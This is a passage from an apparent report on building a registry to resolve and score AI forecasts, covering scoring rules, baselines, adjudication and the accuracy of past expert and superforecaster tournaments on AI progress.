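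Growth rates may be safer to forecast than individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent, while individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But new tasks can affect growth rates too. METR's January update shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

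In November 2026 METR updated the measure again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

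An entry that depends on such a measure should specify the version and how to resolve the prediction if the result is imprecise. For example, it could resolve as true if the whole confidence interval is above the cutoff, false if all of it is below, and unclear otherwise.

### Results that companies control

Forecasters often have to guess both what a result will be and whether a company will publish it. In the AI Digest survey, many forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, the benchmark of hacking tasks, because such scores would attract scrutiny. The best reported score was 82 percent, 20 points above the median forecast, so in this case they overestimated companies' reluctance to report.

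Outside evaluators may see evidence that they cannot publish. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

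A registry could use a report like this to resolve an entry if the entry named METR's conclusion as the outcome in advance. But adjudicators couldn't check that conclusion, so the registry should label the entry as based on confidential evidence. It should also require that the evaluator have the same right to disclose cuts.

For public models, the registry can name a fallback test or pay for its own. It should save the tasks and scoring code when it accepts the entry, set aside the money, and set a rule for which models to test. It should run the test soon after the deadline, before companies withdraw the models. Testing the starting model the same way avoids the FrontierMath problem. Keeping some tasks secret makes it harder for companies to train for them.

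This can be expensive for long tasks. As of its January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. A registry with little money could test a random sample of tasks, or run its own tests only for the questions that matter most.

### Unclear cases

Even with a fallback, some entries will have no clear answer. In the AI Digest survey, 1 of the 11 questions had no result because OpenAI had stopped grading persuasion. One small survey isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen in a registry.

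Adjudicators could handle an unclear entry in three ways. The simplest is to void it, so that nobody gets a score. This makes sense when the measurement no longer exists. But if adjudicators can also void entries that are merely hard to decide, they may remove the closest cases, and anyone who expects to lose has a reason to argue that the wording is ambiguous.

Partial credit rewards a near miss. It might have given Alexander two-thirds of a win in January 2024, when AI got two prompts right and he needed three. That score would give readers some information about progress, but he had bet on reaching three. If closeness matters, the registry should ask at the outset how many prompts AI will get right and score that number, rather than introduce partial credit after seeing the result.

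The third option is for adjudicators to state a probability that the claim was true. For example, nobody had a good measurement of AI's share of all useful code at Anthropic, so adjudicators might conclude that the share had a 30 percent chance of having reached Amodei's 90 percent. The registry would then calculate each forecaster's score for "true" and for "false" and average the two, weighting the first at 30 percent and the second at 70 percent.

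Heart failure trials show why this can be better than demanding proof. Endpoint committees sometimes reject real events because the hospital's documents are incomplete. In the PARAGON-HF trial, the committee's verdicts gave a borderline result. It became nominally positive when researchers used the local doctors' reports, or when experts rejudged the cases by less strict, probabilistic criteria, according to *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*. The positive result may not be right, but a registry that resolves every poorly documented claim as false would similarly penalise people who correctly predicted something that companies kept private.

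If adjudicators can answer with probabilities, cautious ones could say 50 percent whenever a case is hard, and forecasters who also said 50 would do best. The registry should use probabilities only when the question has a definite answer but the evidence is incomplete. If the measurement is no longer available and no fallback works, the registry should void the entry. If the wording is ambiguous, the adjudicators should choose a reading by majority and explain why, or void the entry if no reading is clearly better.

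### AI models as adjudicators

The AI Forecast Ledger already uses two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, to review each verdict in what the site calls a blind check. It also links to archived copies of its evidence and publishes a history of each entry. For example, the history of Hinton's radiologist forecast shows that the editors withdrew their grade on 25 June 2026 and issued a new one a week later.

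That forecast showed that two models can agree on a verdict even when the grading rule tests the wrong thing. Models may also share mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kahan and colleagues calculated that three judges who always make the same errors are no better than one. A registry should therefore measure how often its models are wrong on the same entries before it counts their verdicts as separate votes.

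AI models are also weaker at some kinds of judgement than at others. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are probably more reliable at checking whether a published score exceeds a cutoff than at deciding whether a system has reached AGI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But judging what happened from a file of evidence is a different task, so skill at forecasting doesn't show that a model can do it well. Using AI models as judges also creates a new conflict of interest, because a model could end up grading its own forecasts.

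Models could also favour the companies that built them. Claude gave an F to Amodei, the head of its own developer, but one grade can't rule out bias. A registry can test for bias by submitting the same evidence many times, changing only the forecaster's name or employer, and checking whether the verdict changes. This is hard to do with human adjudicators, who would remember the case.

For now, a model could be one of the two initial adjudicators on entries that depend on a published number. The other should be a person, and people should decide any disagreement or appeal. The registry should publish the model's version and exact instructions with each verdict. It should also have people judge a random sample of entries, including ones where the model and the human adjudicator agreed, without seeing the model's answers.

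## Scoring the forecasts

Once adjudicators have resolved an entry, the registry can score it. Researchers mostly use two formulas for yes-or-no questions. Let p be the probability the forecaster gave, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

- The Brier score is (p − x)². It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.
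- The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln of the probability given to what happened: −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.69, and there is no upper limit.

Lower scores are better under both rules. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

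A simpler formula, the distance between p and x, fails this test. If Ana thinks an event is 70 percent likely, she expects a distance of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which equals 0.7 − 0.4p. That shrinks as p rises, so her best answer is 100 percent, even though she believes 70 percent.

With the Brier score, if her true probability is q, she expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. With the log score, her expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is also lowest at p = q.

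Small changes to a formula can stop a score from being strictly proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score). It gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always saying 50 percent. They called it strictly proper, but a reader pointed out that it isn't, because for a single question it falls linearly with the distance between p and x. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, so a registry can still use it for display.

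A prize for first place also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose 100 people think each of five independent events is 70 percent likely. If 99 of them report 70 percent and the other reports 100 percent for every event, that person comes first whenever all five events happen, which is about 17 percent of the time. Each honest forecaster ties with 98 others and so has a much smaller chance of winning. A registry should therefore publish scores and avoid giving prizes for small sets of questions.

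### The olympiad forecast

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching that standard by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6 percent.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
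|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 |
| Log score | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |
| Log score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The experts' Brier score is about an eighth lower than the superforecasters', while their log score is about a third lower. The Brier scores are closer because they depend on how far each forecast was from 100 percent, and both groups were nearly as far away as possible. The gap between the log scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability of gold was almost four times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters had said 0.023 percent instead of 2.3 percent, their Brier score would have risen by only 0.045, but their log score would have risen by 4.6.

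Because of this sensitivity, anyone who gives 0 percent to something that happens gets an infinite log score, which no later success can offset. A registry can avoid this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, which caps the log score at 6.9, though very rare events need separate rules.

The result is weak evidence about which group forecasts better. Something with a true probability of 2.3 percent happens about once in 43 tries, and the gold medal was only 3.7 times as likely under the experts' probability as under the superforecasters'. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have had the better log score, but by only 0.07. They would need about 20 such wins to make up for this one loss, so a comparison based on a few unlikely events can depend entirely on whether one of them happens.

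One event can change an average score a lot, even in a larger set. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with a prediction market on 16 races. One race was still undecided when Good Judgment published the comparison. The superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.086 or 0.108, depending on who won. That 0.022 difference is larger than their lead over the market, which would be 0.015 in the first case. They would lead in either case, because the market's score would rise too.

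A good average score also doesn't show that someone's probabilities are reliable, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns. Suppose Ben says 95 percent for events that happen 85 percent of the time, and 5 percent for events that happen 15 percent of the time. He is overconfident, but his average Brier score is about 0.14. Ana's forecasts of 60 and 40 percent are perfectly calibrated, but she averages a worse 0.24 because she is much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Someone deciding whether to insure against a risk that Ben puts at 5 percent needs to know that such events happen 15 percent of the time. The registry should therefore also publish how often events happened at each level of stated probability.

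### Forecasting a number

Many AI forecasts are for a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark by December. The forecaster can give a range with a stated chance of containing the answer, and the registry can calculate the share of results that fall inside their ranges. This share, called interval coverage, should be about 80 percent for 80 percent ranges.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked five of his own forecasts this way in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He counted three within his ranges and two that had predicted much slower progress than occurred, although some of the deadlines had not yet passed. Five forecasts are too few to show poor calibration. If all five had been independent 80 percent ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two about 26 percent of the time.

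Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can get exactly 80 percent coverage by giving a range of 0 to 100 percent for eight benchmarks and an extremely narrow range for two more.

Quantile loss fixes this by accounting for the width of the range. A forecaster's 90 percent quantile is the number they think the result has a 90 percent chance of falling below. For a quantile t with forecast f and result y, the loss is t × (y − f) if the result is higher than the forecast and (1 − t) × (f − y) if it is lower. Raising f by one point lowers the loss by t when the result is above f and raises it by 1 − t when the result is below f. The expected loss is lowest when the chance of a result below f is exactly t, so forecasters again do best by reporting what they believe.

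In this example, Ana and Ben expect the same score on a benchmark, but Ana is more confident.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles | 30, 45, 60 | 10, 45, 90 |
| Total loss if the result is 50 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Total loss if the result is 70 | 25.5 | 20.5 |

Ana's narrow range scores better if the result is close to what she expected, but it gives her a larger penalty if the result is far off. If the result is 70, her 90 percent quantile alone adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points to that penalty.

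Benchmark percentages need special care near 0 and 100. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. He had been treating it more like a step from 10 to 12, which was one reason his early forecasts were too slow.

The doubling rule can't apply to scores above 50 percent, because no score can exceed 100. Measuring gains in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, avoids this problem. Going from 2 to 4 percent is then a step of 0.71 and going from 10 to 20 is a step of 0.81, while going from 10 to 12 is only 0.20. Going from 50 to 67 percent is also a step of 0.71, as is going from 96 to 98, which halves the errors.

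Which forecaster scores better can depend on the scale used to measure error. If Ana forecasts 2 percent, Ben forecasts 7 percent and the result is 4 percent, Ana is closer in percentage points (off by 2, against Ben's 3), but Ben is closer in log-odds (off by 0.59, against Ana's 0.71). The registry therefore has to choose the scale before the result comes in.

Log-odds can also exaggerate luck. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the difference between 2 and 4 percent is a single task. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so the registry could add half a success and half a failure to every result. Faulty questions are a problem near the top of the scale, because if 3 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a system that scores 97 percent may have nothing left to improve.

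### When people choose their own questions

Hit rates and average Brier scores are hard to compare when some people make bolder predictions than others. In the next example, Ana and Ben each answer 20 questions, but Ana mostly picks easy ones and Ben mostly picks hard ones. The crowd's score is for the median forecast of everyone who answered.

| | Ana | Ben | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score on easy questions | 0.06 (18 questions) | 0.04 (2 questions) | 0.05 |
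| Average Brier score on hard questions | 0.24 (2 questions) | 0.20 (18 questions) | 0.22 |
| Average over all 20 | 0.078 | 0.184 | – |
| Compared with the crowd on the same questions | 0.011 worse | 0.019 better | – |

Ben does better than Ana on both kinds of question, yet his overall average is more than twice as bad as hers. Comparing each forecaster with the crowd on the questions that forecaster answered puts Ben ahead.

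The simplest remedy is to ask everyone the same questions. Anyone who skips the hard ones then leaves visible gaps, and the registry needs a rule for filling them. ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of AI forecasting systems, enters 50 percent for any missing forecast and requires AI models to answer 95 percent of the questions.

If forecasters answer different questions, the registry can adjust their scores for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that ForecastBench needed this because new AI models and the superforecasters had answered different sets of questions. The adjusted score is the Brier score minus the question's difficulty, plus the average difficulty of all questions. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. For the rest, a statistical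 model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a similar approach, borrowed from school testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different exams.

The third remedy is a peer score, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. But a mediocre forecaster looks good among poor ones, so the registry should show who the peers were.

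The Forecasting Research Institute tested these methods on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reports that difficulty adjustment produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The adjustment may be less accurate on real data. Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's score worsened by only about two-thirds as much as the market's. Subtracting the market's full score therefore gives a small advantage to people who choose hard questions, although this barely affected the superforecasters' result.

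### What to compare a forecast with

A score means little without a baseline. A common measure of skill is 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score), which is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline and negative for one who does worse. On 57 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, Dominus reports an average Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market. The superforecasters' skill is 0.67 against a baseline of always forecasting 50 percent, but 0.17 against the market.

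For AI predictions, a registry could use at least three baselines:

- No change. This is easy to beat on benchmarks, where scores usually rise, but hard to beat on the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.
- Continuation of the trend. Someone has to decide which trend. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new one continued.
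- The crowd median, taken on the same day as the forecast.

The trend baseline also depends on the scale. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 4 to 8 percent in six months. If it keeps gaining four points every six months, it will reach 20 percent in another year and a half. If it keeps taking equal steps in log-odds, it will reach 44 percent. A forecaster who says 30 percent would be optimistic compared with the first baseline and pessimistic compared with the second.

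### AI forecasters as a baseline

AI forecasting systems can provide a baseline for nearly any question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A registry could generate a baseline forecast for every entry on the day it arrives.

AI forecasting systems are now good enough to be a demanding comparison on ordinary questions. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so luck could easily explain the difference between its score and the superforecasters'. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because a test with too few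 questions could miss a real difference.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles. The benchmark had previously asked only yes-or-no questions.

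A separate competition on the forecasting site Metaculus compares AI with people who answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

It is less clear how much of the AI systems' performance on ForecastBench is their own, because the benchmark shows them the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. Dominus calculated that copying the price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on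 the market price, but neither improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. When the benchmark's operators gave their own models the same questions with and without the price, the typical score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50 percent.

A registry should therefore hide the forecaster's probability and any market price from its AI baseline, or run the baseline both with and without them. It should also run the baseline before the outcome is known, because a model asked about a past event may have seen the result in training or may find it through a search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes.

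These systems are weak at forecasting AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved one in September. If so, anyone who expected fast progress could easily have beaten that baseline. The registry should therefore report results against the trend and the crowd as well. It should also keep one version of the AI forecaster fixed for several years, because if the baseline improves every few months, a person's skill will seem to decline even if their forecasts are as good as ever.

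### Ten benchmarks, one trend

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Suppose Ana thinks the recent fast trend has a 30 percent chance of lasting another year. She expects scores on ten benchmarks to pass their thresholds if it lasts and none to pass if it doesn't, so she gives each a 30 percent chance. The trend lasts, and all ten pass.

Ana's Brier score is 0.49 on every question. If the questions were independent, ten events with a 30 percent chance would all happen only about once in 170,000 tries, and her probabilities would look far too low. But all ten questions depended on a single outcome, which she had given a 30 percent chance, so the result shouldn't count heavily against her. Ben said 90 percent each time and scores 0.01 on all ten, which makes him look very accurate even though the ten scores reflect only one correct forecast.

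Todd's misses show how this can happen. He underestimated progress on two benchmarks, FrontierMath in mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro in programming, and he blames many of his slow forecasts on his uncertainty about the same trend.

By a standard formula, if every pair among n questions has correlation r, together they contain roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and fifty with a correlation of 0.5 to about two. Adding more benchmark questions therefore helps very little. Questions about other subjects, such as laws, company revenue or employment, help more, and so do questions from different years.

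The registry should group related questions before anyone answers them. It can average each forecaster's scores within a group and then average across groups, so that ten questions about similar benchmarks count as one. To estimate the margin of error, it should resample whole groups instead of single questions. The margin may still be too small, because a year of unexpectedly fast progress could affect every group.

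### Fixing the scoring plan

If the registry makes any of these choices after the results are in, it can favour somebody. Clinical trials limit this risk with a statistical analysis plan, in which investigators specify their calculations before they see which treatment did better. A registry needs to publish a similar dated plan before it accepts its first forecast.

ForecastBench shows how scoring choices can change a headline result even when nobody is trying to mislead. When the institute switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index, its projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027. The forecasts were the same, but a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The index includes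 the average difficulty of all questions, which had risen.

A plan for questions about 2027 could say:

- Main score: the average Brier score relative to the crowd median, with log scores published next to it.
- Numerical questions: quantile loss at 10, 50 and 90 percent, reported separately, using log-odds for benchmark percentages.
- Dates: the forecast in force on the first day of each quarter, so that frequent updates don't count extra.
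- Missing forecasts: the crowd median, with the number of gaps shown. Someone who skips a question then neither gains nor loses against the crowd.
- Baselines: no change, a named trend with its data and scale, and one fixed version of an AI forecaster.
- Groups: a published list that assigns every question to a group.
- Rankings: none until at least 30 groups have resolved, and none without a margin of error.
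- Void questions: counted but not scored.

Staff can test the plan before the first deadline on invented results, including some for a year in which scores on every benchmark jump at once. If they later find a mistake, they can amend the plan, but they should publish the results under both the old and new rules.

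## What scored surveys and tournaments show about expert accuracy

No existing project follows every rule in such a plan, but a few have asked a known group of people the same dated questions and later compared the answers with events. Their results give some evidence of how well experts and superforecasters predict AI, and also show how hard it is to be sure.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more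 accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI: MATH, the International Mathematical Olympiad, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), and QuALITY (a test of answering questions about long passages of text).

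| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how related the four outcomes were. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the full set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to one event, the ratio is only between 2 and 4, the range for the individual questions.

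The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts' better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect a habit of expecting a lot from their own field rather than special insight into language models, though two fields are too few to tell.

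The participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile in the tournament. Individually, however, they did not beat either the no-change baseline or the trend baseline. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. That explanation is fair for the questions on nuclear weapons, but not for those on AI benchmarks, where a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

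Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend. A median helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It can't correct an error that nearly everybody makes in the same direction, as most participants did on AI.

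More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The scores so far don't help much in deciding whom to believe on such questions, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey about 2025 had very different participants. Binksmith and colleagues recruited 421 people, mostly by advertising on X and in a newsletter, and collected their forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more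 than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

These were mainly junior people who already expected AI to move fast, so they don't represent experts in general. They are useful for testing whether such enthusiasts exaggerate.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
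| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

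The respondents did well on benchmarks. Two medians were almost exact (though, as the previous sections explained, each has a flaw that makes the forecast look better than it was), two were too low and one was too high. The overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, was seven points, but it should count about as much as the 12.6-point underestimate on OSWorld because the two errors are nearly equal in log-odds (0.55 and 0.57).

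Respondents who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench argued that companies were training models specifically to do well on it, and that benchmark scores often climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81 percent. Models had collectively solved 87 percent of the problems, but no single model had solved all of those. On Cybench, many respondents wrote that the tasks looked hard, and they didn't extend the existing trend. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their predictions were 20 points too low.

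The forecasters' largest miss was on revenue, and part of it wasn't their fault. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated number therefore accounts for roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year.

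Respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern, overestimating how much it would rise. A forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median response. Some people expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading national issue during 2025, but it didn't become one.

Between 35 and 40 percent of those who answered each question also gave an 80 percent range. About 77 percent of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80 percent, but for revenue only 58 percent did. People who chose to give a range may have been more careful than those who didn't.

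Respondents who expected AI to overtake human workers by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

### What LEAP's forecasts show so far

No full accuracy report on the LEAP panel seems to exist yet, only the Forecasting Research Institute's commentary on individual questions and a review by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

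| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

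The LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts were much less accurate than those of the AI Digest respondents. In January 2025, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent. Seven months later, most LEAP members expected less than 32 percent, even though they had more information and their forecast gave AI an extra year to improve. The two surveys may have given respondents different starting scores, since independent tests put OpenAI's o3 below the company's own figure. But the panel also expected slow progress over the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 23 percent of experts, and 6 percent of the public, expected AI to have essentially mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

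Experts underestimated AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the miss is less dramatic than it looks because its size depends on a handful of problems. Their median forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth nearly seven points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent, which would be eight problems if it comes from the same set.

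METR's 80 percent time horizon, which requires success four times out of five instead of half the time, stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the growth that panellists expected by December happened in under three weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At the 131-day doubling time METR had estimated for the 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would grow from three hours to eight in about six months.

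All of these tallies are biased towards finding underestimates. If someone forecasts $90 billion for December and revenue passes $100 billion in July, the forecast already looks too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until December. Todd's own median for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he admits may prove too optimistic, but nobody can count it as a miss yet. A registry should wait to publish summary figures until every question with the same deadline has closed.

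At least one LEAP question has closed. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. The panel's starting figure for work hours, from November 2024, was 4.1 percent, so most forecasters apparently expected no growth.

LEAP's best-known number is the panel's 23 percent for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Members were predicting what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. The institute at first reported the number as a probability, but corrected its wording after readers objected. A member who is certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who is guessing. The number can be scored as a forecast of a vote, but not as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

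### Researchers and the Millennium Prize problems

The longest-running evidence on what AI researchers expect comes from surveys by AI Impacts. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Most of their forecasts concern dates decades away. The median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

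Nobody can score those dates yet, but the change between them is informative. If an event hasn't happened, the passage of time alone should push a forecaster's date slightly later. The date instead moved 14 years earlier in seven years, which suggests that the first forecast was too late or that the second is an overreaction. Different people answered each time, which weakens this inference. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of the ability to do every task, the median date was 2116.

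The surveys' questions about mathematics can already be checked. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top journal. Most of the other forecasts that could be compared with the previous year's had moved earlier. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a Millennium-class problem was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By then AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

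A median of 2054 is compatible with a small chance of success by 2026, so we can't tell from the survey exactly how surprised each researcher should be. LEAP asked its experts for probabilities, and in August and September 2025 they gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

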